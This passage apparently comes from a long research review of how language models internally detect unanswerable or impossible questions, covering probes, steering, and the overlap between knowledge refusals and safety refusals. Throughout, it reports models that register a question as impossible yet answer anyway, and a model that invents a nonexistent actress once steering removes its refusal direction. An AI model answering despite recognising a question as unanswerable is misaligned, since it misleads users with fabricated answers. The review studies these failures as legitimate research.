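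Transfer between mathematics and passages varied much more. The layer changes in the table because Kamiński and colleagues added MuSiQue and KUQ to their original four datasets, which changed the best average layer in three models. In Qwen3.5-9B, it moved from layer 20 to layer 29. An AUROC of 0.17 means that the probe ranked the answerable question as more likely to be unanswerable in 83% of pairs. Neither hypothesis predicts this reversal. The probe was probably detecting some other property that varies in opposite ways in the two datasets.

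The SelfAware probes seem to be the best evidence for separate signals. They had AUROCs of about 0.995 on SelfAware itself but performed close to chance on SUM.

Before the first transfer run, the researchers decided to conclude that the signals were separate if the average AUROC on other datasets was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this condition on the original four datasets, and all six did when each probe's layer depended only on its training dataset. This shows that detectors lose much of their accuracy on new datasets, but because the rule averages over every pair of datasets, including the two mathematics ones, it can't identify which grounds have separate signals.

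The results were more encouraging when the researchers trained a probe on two grounds and tested it on the third. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the AUROC was 0.94 on passages, 0.81 on questions nobody can answer and 0.78 on mathematics. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results. Still, an AUROC of 0.94 on a ground the probe wasn't trained on would be surprising if the signals were completely separate.

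### How wording can mislead a probe

Wording is a simpler possible explanation for the near-failure to transfer from SelfAware to SUM. SelfAware's two classes use such different words that the word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94. Kamiński and colleagues built it on TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that ignore order and give less weight to words that appear in many texts.

A shortcut of this kind can make transfer look better or worse than it is. KUQ has the same flaw as SelfAware, and a word-based classifier trained on either dataset reached 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe could therefore transfer between them by recognising only philosophical or speculative wording. The same probe would not find such wording in SUM, where both classes consist of mathematics problems, so it could fail there even if the model represented the two grounds in exactly the same way.

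Minimal pairs, in which each unanswerable question has a nearly identical answerable partner, remove most of this problem. The word-based classifier scores 0.24 on SUM, well below chance, perhaps because some pairs were split between the training and test data. The classifier would then tend to give the test question its partner's label, which is always wrong.

Wording also affects steering. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built directions from matched pairs of prompts, using templates for ambiguous questions, invented names and harmful requests. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. They also built directions the usual way, from separate datasets of questions to answer and questions to decline. At equal strength, the directions from matched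 pairs changed the model's abstention rate more, presumably because the other directions also captured differences in wording unrelated to abstaining.

### Three checks on the separation

Kamiński and colleagues tried three times to find out whether models have a separate representation for questions that nobody can answer, or whether the questions' wording had only made it seem so.

They first repeated the SelfAware test with KUQ. Probes trained on KUQ also transferred poorly to SUM, with AUROCs of 0.65 or lower in five of the six models. But at the layer chosen from the original four datasets, three models exceeded 0.65. Even a clear failure would not have settled much, because KUQ shares SelfAware's shortcut.

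Next, they fitted a linear map from TF-IDF scores to hidden states on the training questions, subtracted its predictions to remove the part of each hidden state predictable from the words, and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so the hidden states contain more than information about vocabulary. In three models, the new probes also transferred much better to SUM, with AUROCs rising to between 0.77 and 0.80, as expected if the original probes had relied on wording and missed a signal that the two grounds share.

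The three models that improved this much have 12, 27 and 31 billion parameters, while the three that stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 have 8 or 9 billion. Larger models may have a more general signal, but six models from four families are too few to tell.

In the remaining check, the researchers measured the angle between the direction for questions nobody can answer and the plane through the mathematics and passage directions. They then subtracted the angle between the mathematics and passage directions. The result was positive in all six models, which means that questions nobody can answer are further from the other two grounds than those two are from each other. Directions from two halves of the same dataset were 14° to 29° apart through sampling noise alone, and the angles between grounds were well above that.

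However, angles depend on the scale of each hidden-state dimension. For example, the directions (4, 1) and (4, −1) are 28° apart. If the first dimension varies four times as much as the second, dividing it by four gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90° apart. Whitening applies this kind of correction to every dimension and also accounts for dimensions that vary together. After whitening, the extra separation was not reliably positive in any model, and in three it was reliably negative.

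| Model | SelfAware to SUM (AUROC) | Same, words removed | KUQ to SUM, new and original layer | Extra angle | Extra angle, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52, 0.68 | +5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65, 0.65 | +8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74, 0.75 | +5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45, 0.45 | +6.2° | −2.4° |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60, 0.60 | +15.9° | +0.6° |
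| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59, 0.71 | +10.0° | +1.4° |

Going by Sadeghi and Becker's results, whitened angles are more relevant to detection and unscaled angles may be more relevant to steering, so neither set is correct for every purpose.

Kamiński and colleagues call the question unresolved, and the table supports that view. If models represented unknowability separately, SelfAware and KUQ should transfer to each other better than SelfAware transfers to mathematics. With the words removed, this held in four models, though the margin in Qwen3.5-9B was only 0.02. In both Gemma models, SelfAware transferred better to mathematics than to KUQ. The choice of passage dataset also matters, since replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue reversed the unscaled angle result for both Gemma models.

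Removing the words is also an imperfect control. Sentence structure alone can reveal a question's source. Some words, such as "will" in a question about the future, are part of what makes the question unanswerable, so subtracting their effect may remove some of the signal.

### Ambiguous questions

Research on ambiguity provides a separate test. An ambiguous question usually lacks a detail needed to determine a single answer, so in principle it resembles a mathematics problem with a missing quantity.

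In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect ambiguous questions from the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from AmbigQA, which contains real searches with several possible answers, and SituatedQA, where the answer depends on a time or place. The probes classified 91% to 97% of questions correctly. Almost all of this accuracy came from a single number in the hidden state in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and from three numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The same numbers were the most important in both datasets, and probes that used only those numbers transferred well from one dataset to the other.

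A general "ambiguity" signal is one explanation, but question length is another. The clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with more detail. For example, "NBA" was added to "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" Zhang and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a question. Language models often have a few hidden-state values that are huge at the first token and small everywhere else. If such a value is 300 at the first token and near zero afterwards, its average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and 20 for one of 15, so a probe could estimate question length from that average alone.

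This would explain why so few numbers were enough, why they were the same in both datasets, and why the signal appeared within the first five layers. The probes labeled 89% to 98% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be longer than searches.

Changing only the three numbers in Llama made it abstain on 52% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions it had previously answered, compared with 63% for changing the whole hidden state. In the other two models, changing the single number gave abstention rates of only 13% and 18%. The steering effect is consistent with the ambiguity account, but it does not show that the probe had detected ambiguity. The steering vector came from comparing ambiguous questions that the model declined with clear ones that it answered, so it also includes a contribution from the coming abstention.

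AmbigQA allows a better test because some of its questions were unambiguous without added detail. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses these alongside 575 ambiguous questions and their 2,460 rewrites, and finds that models can recognise ambiguity when asked but seldom ask the user for clarification. If a probe separated the ambiguous questions from originally clear ones of similar length, the result would be much harder to attribute to length or added detail.

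Itai and colleagues found a weaker signal for ambiguity with a different method. They read hidden states at the last token of the question, mainly in Qwen3-4B, and compared the distance between the group averages with the variation within the groups. This ratio rose to a peak of 1.15 in the middle layers for invented names but did not rise notably for ambiguous questions.

### A shared signal, or a shared way of declining?

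The experiments by Itai and colleagues also suggest that different kinds of unanswerable questions may have something in common. Their directions for ambiguity and for invented names had a cosine of 0.16 (an angle of about 81°). Random directions in this model have cosines of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the overlap is small but greater than expected by chance. Still, steering with either direction also changed how often the model abstained on the other kind of question.

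The largest overlap, with a cosine of 0.19, was between the directions for invented names and harmful requests. A request for a tutorial on picking a lock has an answer, so the overlap cannot be a signal that the answer is missing. It more likely has something to do with declining. Without steering, the model refused every harmful request in the test and few of the harmless ones, so the direction for harmful requests includes nearly all of the difference between declining and answering. Subtracting that direction led the model to invent an actress, Emily Lacey, for a film role that did not exist.

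This overlap supports an intermediate hypothesis, in which models detect different problems separately but pass the results to a common mechanism for declining. Itai and colleagues describe compatible findings by Joad and colleagues (2026), who compared many categories of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests. The categories had distinct directions, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between correct and excessive refusals. If the hypothesis is right, steering should transfer between kinds of unanswerable question more readily than detection does. A detector that reads the common mechanism might also miss the questions that matter most for a gate, which are those where the model has detected a problem but is about to answer anyway.

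### False premises

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested transfer to false premises by applying probes trained on SelfAware to CREPE. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70, not far below the 0.69 to 0.73 of probes trained on CREPE itself, which the paper takes as evidence of a shared direction. The passage-based directions of Lavi and colleagues, by contrast, did only slightly better than guessing on CREPE.

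A second test in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* avoided SelfAware's vocabulary by giving Gemma 2 2B the same factual questions about real and invented countries. The SelfAware probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Both results are well above chance but far below the 0.98 that the SelfAware probe reached on its own dataset. They suggest that some of the signal is shared, but that most of SelfAware's near-perfect score comes from features particular to that dataset. The invented countries may also have triggered a signal for unfamiliar names, so this is weak evidence about false premises in general.

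*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) points to a mechanism specific to false-premise questions. It links errors to particular attention heads that focus on nearby tokens and give little weight to the connection between the subject and the false claim about it. This may explain why a model accepts a false premise. The paper doesn't show whether another part of the model detects the problem, or whether that part also responds to missing quantities.

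### Detectors of wrong answers

Researchers have asked a similar question about errors on answerable questions. Their results cover many more tasks, but they apply to unanswerable questions only by analogy, except where the model answers wrongly because it never learned the fact.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly on 16 datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and programming. In models not further trained to follow instructions, most probes did little better than guessing on other datasets, and most of their directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. The exceptions were among similar tasks. For example, probes trained on any one of three sets of mathematics word problems also worked on the other two.

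The near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for separate signals than they seem. Many of the probes were only moderately accurate on their own datasets, and a few did no better than guessing, so their directions must be noisy. If two independent estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.3 with the true one, their expected cosine with each other is only about 0.09. The poor transfer is weak evidence for the same reason, since a bad estimate of a general signal would also transfer poorly.

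Cohen and colleagues also found that transfer improved after instruction tuning, or after training with a special token for "I don't know". This could be because learning to decline creates a common mechanism, or because such training makes an existing general signal easier to read.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used stronger detectors, which read hidden states at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, their AUROCs were 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics. Across ten datasets, most detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another scored above 0.5, the chance level, which at first suggests a general signal for truth.

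The researchers compared these scores with a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. Transferred probes rarely beat it. The researchers also reversed the ranking of any probe that did worse than chance, so an AUROC of 0.4 counted as 0.6, which explains part of the probes' modest advantage over guessing. The probes that beat the baseline were mainly transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals for truth.

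As with unanswerable questions, transfer is good between similar tasks and unreliable elsewhere. It may also depend on the detector's input. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared 19 ways of representing a model's activity to predict errors. Raw hidden states worked well on the datasets used for training, but more structured summaries held up better on new ones. A detector may therefore fail to transfer because it uses the wrong summary of the model's activity, even though the underlying signal is more general than the failure suggests.

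### A dataset that could decide

Kamiński and colleagues say that they would need questions nobody can answer whose wording matches that of the answerable ones. Such questions are harder to write than altered mathematics problems, because one cannot make a fact unknown by deleting a number. One solution is to combine people and facts so that every word appears equally often in both classes:

| Question | Answerable? |
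|---|---|
| On what exact date was Mozart born? | Yes |
| On what exact date was Shakespeare born? | No, because only his baptism is on record |
| Where exactly is Mozart's grave? | No, because nobody knows which plot it was |
| Where exactly is Shakespeare's grave? | Yes |

Neither the name nor the type of question predicts the label, and all four questions have the same style. Both people are famous, so a detector of unfamiliar names would not predict it either. A probe trained on a few hundred such sets would have little to learn except whether the fact is known.

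To compare the reasons questions are unanswerable, the researcher would also need versions of the same questions with other defects. One could supply a passage that omits Mozart's birth date, ask when "he" was born without saying who, or ask when Mozart met Shakespeare. The passage version would need an instruction to answer only from the passage, and every other version should include a passage of similar length so that the defect can't be inferred from the format.

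The researcher would train a probe on each ground and test it on all the others, using only questions the model goes on to answer, so that the probes could not transfer merely by detecting an upcoming abstention. If the probes worked nearly as well on other grounds as on their own, that would be good evidence of a general signal. If they worked well on their own ground but fell to about 0.5 on the others, at every layer and with or without whitening, separate signals would be the better explanation.

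## Why do models answer when the signal is present?

Du and Hu call it an encoding failure if a model answers an unanswerable question because it never detected the problem, and a routing failure if it detected the problem but answered anyway.

When a model wrongly answers a question, its hidden states should differ between encoding and routing failures. Those from an encoding failure should resemble the hidden states of answerable questions, so a detector should miss them, but it should flag those from a routing failure. Lavi and colleagues found a direction that flagged most of the unanswerable RepLiQA questions that Llama answered, which is some evidence of routing failures for missing passages. Scoring rules that reward guessing are one plausible cause of these failures.

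### Impossible mathematics and code

Du and Hu looked for routing failures in a setting where the correct labels are easy to check. They built 800 pairs each of mathematics and Python prompts. Each pair matches an impossible prompt, such as 84 ÷ 0, with one that applies the same operation to valid input. Every prompt begins with "Answer concisely", and prompt length predicts the labels no better than guessing.

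They tested 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using a variant of the difference in means:

1. Find the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable prompts vary most.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along those directions.
3. Subtract the average of what remains for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones.
4. Score a new prompt by the cosine between what remains of its hidden state and this difference.

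Answerable prompts differ in topic, wording and format, so the second step should remove much of the variation unrelated to answerability. The average AUROC was 0.939, and every combination of model and dataset scored at least 0.84. Without the removal step, the same method reached 0.907, so the step helped only a little.

The average AUROC of 0.939 includes impossible prompts that the models handled correctly. In the four models studied most closely, 184 of 386 responses to impossible prompts (48%) acknowledged the problem. An AUROC is an average over the impossible prompts, so if the other models acknowledge the problem about as often, the detector's AUROC on the rest must be at least (0.939 − 0.48) / 0.52, or about 0.88, even if it was perfect on that 48%. The signal would then usually be present when a model answers an impossible prompt, as the routing explanation predicts.

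The average also hides large differences between kinds of impossibility. The table gives the range of AUROCs across eight models.

| Kind of problem | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mathematics: division by zero | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Mathematics: sum of a divergent series | 1.00 |
| Mathematics: trigonometric function at an undefined point | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Mathematics: inverse of a singular matrix | 0.55 to 0.96 |
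| Code: division by zero | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Code: a method that the object does not have | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Code: a list position or key that does not exist | 0.58 to 0.98 |

A zero after a division sign is visible in the prompt, whereas finding out that a matrix has no inverse takes a calculation. The paper's two opening examples, cot(−540°) and (1).startswith("1"), both belong to categories where detection is weak. Routing may explain most of the failures on division by zero, but a model that gives a value for cot(−540°) may not have worked out that the sine is zero.

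### The angle with safety refusal

Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with the safety-refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. The average cosine between the two was only 0.087, or an angle of about 85°. The directions should be similar if models declined impossible questions and harmful requests through the same mechanism. Du and Hu conclude that the mechanism for refusing harmful requests does not use the impossibility signal.

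This angle depends on the removal step. In the full hidden states, the average cosine was 0.240, and 0.781 for Gemma 3 4B on code. Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to topic, format and sentence structure, which they expect the removed directions to carry. But the two prompts in a pair largely share their topic and format, and the removed directions still separated impossible prompts from possible ones with an AUROC of 0.890. Some of the removed information is therefore probably related to impossibility. The safety-refusal direction also separated the mathematics prompts fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.834. The two directions are clearly different, but the cosine of 0.087 may understate how much they have in common.

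Safety refusal may also be the wrong comparison. In the four models studied most closely, none of the impossible prompts produced a standard refusal such as "I cannot answer". When these models handled a prompt correctly, they said the expression was undefined or would raise an error. A weak connection to safety refusal therefore can't explain why they responded correctly only about half the time.

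To study that response directly, Du and Hu computed another direction from only the impossible prompts. They subtracted the average hidden state for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts where it acknowledged the problem. In six combinations of model and dataset, this direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. This fits the routing explanation, in which recognising a problem and responding to it are related but separate. However, each of these directions comes from only about 50 prompts, and sampling noise tends to lower the cosine between estimated directions, so the true cosines may be higher.

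The impossibility signal does not come from chat training. The same method detected impossible mathematics with an average AUROC of 0.98 in six base models, which had only been pretrained. The signal's cosine with the harmful-minus-harmless direction was on average only 0.037 higher in chat models from the same families. One of the base models, Llama 3.1 70B, rarely refuses harmful requests, so the researchers could not confirm that its harmful-minus-harmless direction is related to refusal. For the other five pairs, chat training seems to have left the two signals nearly as separate as before.

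### Steering with the impossibility direction

Du and Hu tested whether the signal affects the response by adding the impossibility direction to the hidden states for possible prompts and subtracting it for impossible prompts where the model had acknowledged the problem. The table shows the percentage of responses that changed minus the percentage that changed with a random direction of the same length, at the best of four strengths.

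| Model | Mathematics: adding | Mathematics: subtracting | Code: adding | Code: subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Adding the direction made models report problems that did not exist, and subtracting it made them answer questions they had correctly rejected. The direction can therefore influence the response, at least on mathematics and code. The figures for subtraction are imprecise because each is based on 15 to 29 prompts.

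In many of the weaker results, steering broke the model's output before it changed the decision. At the second-highest strength, Mistral 7B produced meaningless text on about 10% of prompts, compared with 32% to 46% for the other three models. Steering was also weak on SQuAD questions, where adding the direction changed 4 to 24 percentage points more responses than adding a random direction. The reverse test was uninformative there because each model had acknowledged missing information on at most four prompts.

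A language model following written rules did most of the labeling for these responses. The first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every response. A second check, also assisted by a language model, overturned 10 of 37 apparent successes for Mistral 7B on code, often because the response answered normally and then added an irrelevant warning. The three sets of results for Qwen3 8B did not receive this check. Du and Hu had earlier labeled the same responses by keyword matching. The written rules were stricter and lowered 17 of the 24 measured effects.

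Both steering tests start from prompts that the model handled correctly, whereas the routing explanation is about impossible prompts that it answers. A coarser test on 16 models included such prompts. At the best strength, steering reduced the share of impossible prompts with wrong answers by an average of 13 percentage points for mathematics, 9 for code and 0.4 for missing passages. If the only fault were a signal too weak to trigger abstention, strengthening it should have helped more, although damage to the output may have limited the effect.

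### How the decision builds up

A routing failure should have a location in the network, and Nguyen and colleagues tried to find it. Their measure, Δ, is the model's top score for starting an answer minus its top score for starting an abstention. The final hidden state is a sum of what each attention head and each feed-forward block has added to it, so the measure also splits into a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

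Here v₁ is the contribution of the first component, and so on, while κ collects a few constant terms. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

To find the components that matter, the researchers multiplied each component's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the numbers towards 0, and in another they pushed them towards 1. A component counts as "commitment-promoting" if its number stays high despite the push towards 0, and as "abstention-promoting" if its number stays low despite the push towards 1. Across ten models, a median of 5.2% of components fell into one of the two groups.

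On unanswerable questions, the running total favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to abstain. For the questions the model declined, the total dropped sharply only after that point. This drop is the late and often insufficient correction mentioned earlier.

Removing components gave less clear results. As expected, removing the abstention-promoting ones changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than the other way (7.8%). Removing the commitment-promoting ones should have made abstention more common, but it changed 31.7% of decisions towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining. It also reduced the AUROC of Δ by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. This is probably because the gating procedure selects components by how much more they favour answering on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.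 As well as pushing the model to answer, these components carry much of the information about which questions are answerable.

The sum may lose some of that information. A classifier given the selected contributions separately had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for Δ. A classifier given the same number of randomly chosen components reached 0.757, so training a classifier does not by itself explain the gain. This is good evidence for a routing failure, because the separate contributions contain a distinction that the model's final preference only partly reflects.

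The method counts only what each component adds directly to the output scores, so it would miss an early component that detects a missing fact but affects the output only through later components. The late drop in Δ therefore does not conflict with the evidence that detectors work well in middle layers. The model may detect the problem in its middle layers, with the effect on the output scores appearing only near the end.

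The gap also appears in models that answer questions about images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) finds that these models' hidden states clearly distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but the models' direct answers do not reflect the distinction.

### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the directions for knowledge refusal and safety refusal largely coincide, which seems to conflict with the near-right angle that Du and Hu report.

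Their data consist of 213 sets of four similar questions. The example that guided the writing asks how to find a phone number:

- for a character in a novel, which the model should decline because no such number exists
- for a named person who lives in the user's building, which it should decline for privacy reasons
- for the Library of Congress, the answerable version of the question about the character
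- for the building's management office, the harmless version of the question about the neighbour

The researchers used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse both harmful and unanswerable questions. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless or answerable versions of the questions from the average for the refused questions. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, measured at the layer where they agreed most closely. In two newer models, the similarity was 0.72 and 0.78.

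Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. This gives no information beyond the cosine between the two directions, because a cosine of c always gives a projection of √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for perpendicular directions.

Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing through a shared mechanism and then specifies the reason in its last layers. Safety refusals would then transfer better because they depend more on the shared mechanism. In one of the retrained models, the shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference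 between the two directions separated legal and privacy terms from words about what is currently available.

The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. A probe for knowledge refusals can do well by recognising invented names, which the safety questions don't contain. The figures are also accuracies at a fixed threshold, so a general shift in scores between the two kinds of question could lower them even if the probe still ranked the questions well.

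Some of the high cosine could come from how the researchers made the control questions. They instructed a language model to prefer public institutions in both sets of controls. In the example, both questions that the tested model should decline are about an individual, while both controls are about an organisation. A direction from organisations to individuals would then appear in both comparisons, regardless of whether the model refuses. Son and colleagues checked that shared sentence templates could not explain the result, but that check does not rule out a shared change in content.

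### Why the two angles can differ

The most important difference is probably how the models behaved. Son and colleagues kept a set of questions only if all six models declined the two questions they should decline and answered the two controls. Du and Hu kept impossible prompts regardless of how the models responded, and the models they checked never used standard refusal language on these prompts.

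The earlier formula for a difference in means, v = q + (a_U − a_A) × r, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, so that its safety-refusal direction is q_S + r, where q_S represents harmfulness and r the coming refusal. Suppose also that it refuses a share a of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones, which gives the direction q + a × r. If q, q_S and r are perpendicular, q and q_S have length 1 and r has length ρ, the cosine between the two directions is

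aρ² / √((1 + a²ρ²)(1 + ρ²))

With ρ² = 3, the results are:

| Share of unanswerable questions refused | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.75 |

The same model could therefore produce a cosine near zero on prompts it never refuses and 0.75 on questions it always refuses, even though its signals for impossibility and harmfulness are unrelated in both cases. The value of ρ is arbitrary, and real signals need not be perpendicular, but the calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. There may be a shared refusal mechanism that impossible mathematics does not activate.

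Other differences between the studies may also help explain why Du and Hu found a lower cosine. They removed 100 directions before measuring the angle, but this explains only part of the gap, since their average cosine in the full hidden states was still just 0.240. They also compared mathematics and code with harmful requests on unrelated topics, whereas Son and colleagues matched topic and format across both kinds of refusal and reported the cosine from the layer where it was highest.

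The two studies also make their questions unanswerable in different ways, one with broken formal rules and the other with invented or unverifiable things. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because Itai and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.19 between their directions for invented names and harmful requests.

A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would put impossible mathematics, invented names, missing passages and borderline safety requests into matched sets with similar wording, and use the same models, layers and hidden states for all of them. The researchers would then sort the questions by what each model did, and compute every direction twice:

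- from questions that the model declined, compared with controls that it answered
- from questions of the same kind that it answered anyway, compared with the same controls

If the directions agree only when they are computed from declined questions, they share the decision to decline. If they also agree when computed from answered questions, the model has a shared warning signal that exists before the decision and sometimes fails to affect it. Running both analyses with and without the removal step would show how much the angle between the directions depends on that step.

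### Good detectors and good steering directions

There is a further reason to be careful about the claim that a model has a signal and ignores it. A probe may combine the numbers in a hidden state in a way that no later part of the model does. Sadeghi and Becker studied this by comparing a range of directions between the best detector and the plain difference in means, v:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the matrix of within-group variation described earlier, and I is the identity matrix. The vector w is close to the fully corrected direction when λ is small and turns towards v as λ grows.

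In the earlier two-number example, v is (3, 4) and the fully corrected direction is (−1, 5). Steering along the corrected direction lowers the first number when it should raise it, and only about 67% of the push goes in the direction of v. Setting λ to 1.5, the average variance per number in this example, makes w proportional to (3.5, 11) and raises that share to 94%.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions that had the same side effects on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best when λ was about one to three times the average variance, and steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. The best steering directions lay at least as close to v as the best detectors did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

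For truthfulness, the best detector's direction steered poorly, but for sentiment it steered about as well as the difference in means. For "unknown", the property closest to unanswerability, the detector's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for the difference in means. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions had almost the same effect.

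Steering along a probe's direction may have little effect because that direction is a poor way to change the property, so a weak effect does not show that the model ignores the property. A direction can also work differently in different models. When researchers transferred directions for "unknown" from one model to another, the detectors kept 89% to 96% of their advantage over guessing, but steering kept only 30% to 79% of its effect.

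The same experiment provides evidence of encoding failures. Sadeghi and Becker called an error confident if the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of five further attempts, and uncertain if it did so in at most two. Detectors flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, and steering towards "unknown" had little effect on the confident ones. When the model makes a confident error, it may have little signal to route. That would also fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's confident error about the Karpathy paper.

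### Does a detectable signal mean that the model knows?

Du and Hu sometimes write that a model "knows" a question is impossible. They mean only that a simple linear detector can read this from the hidden state before the model responds, not that the model will use that information.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why such a signal may not amount to a belief. They tested two methods for detecting from a model's hidden states whether it takes a statement to be true, and the resulting detectors often failed on simple negations of statements like those used in training. They also argue that in any training set many properties coincide with truth, such as being widely believed, so high accuracy does not show which of them the detector has learned. A detector of impossible mathematics might similarly respond to expressions that often appear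 next to error messages.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They treat this as an empirical question, and argue that tracking what is true could help a model predict text. In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four tests for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

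The impossibility signal is accurate overall, but not for undefined trigonometric functions. A coherent signal would give the same result for equivalent questions, such as cot(−540°) and cos(−540°)/sin(−540°), but Du and Hu do not report testing this. The signal is only partly uniform across types of question, since detectors built from impossible mathematics had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.90 on false premises, depending on the model.

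Steering is the natural evidence that a model uses a signal, but it can mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes models with extra pathways planted in them. When researchers searched for the intervention that best changed the models' output on a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful changes went through the planted pathways instead of the models' own mechanism. This is a particular concern for directions chosen by their effect on behaviour, such as those of Lavi and colleagues, and less of a concern for Du and Hu's direction, which they computed from averages without optimising for that effect.

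A signal can guide some of a model's responses and not others. This is one reply to the objection that a belief has to guide action, so a model that answers an impossible question does not believe it is impossible. In *CARD* (2026), steering four vision-language models along a "belief" direction changed their answers to questions about what a character believes or knows, but not their predictions of what the character would do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents in a simple grid world could act badly while the relevant information was still available in their hidden states. It separates errors in estimating a situation from errors in preferring or choosing an action.

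An intervention can change even what a model writes next without changing its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory intervention that greatly changed which answer a model was about to mention during its reasoning. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

For impossible questions, a researcher could test more directly whether the model uses the signal by separately asking it to compute cot(−540°) and to say whether cot(−540°) has a value. Suppose the model answers 0 to the first request and "no" to the second, and subtracting the impossibility direction changes the "no" to "yes". The model would then be using the signal to make a judgment it can report, even though it does not apply that judgment when asked for the value. If the model says "yes" without the subtraction, the case for calling the signal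 knowledge is much weaker, even if a probe can read it accurately.

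## Does step-by-step reasoning help models notice missing information?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less often than their ordinary versions, even though writing out the steps should in principle help a model notice missing information. For example, a model that works through the problem about Samanta, Mark and Eric has to look for Eric's score, and should find that it isn't there. Researchers can use the traces to help explain the lower abstention rate, by checking whether a model mentioned the missing information before it answered.

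### Longer reasoning on flawed problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. The model generated thousands of tokens over several minutes, then answered 2.

The researchers also removed one number from each of 582 school word problems and compared the models' responses to the altered and original problems. The last model in the table is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning.

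| Model | Type | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, number removed | Abstained when number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 246 | 219 | 44% |
| OpenAI o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 25% |

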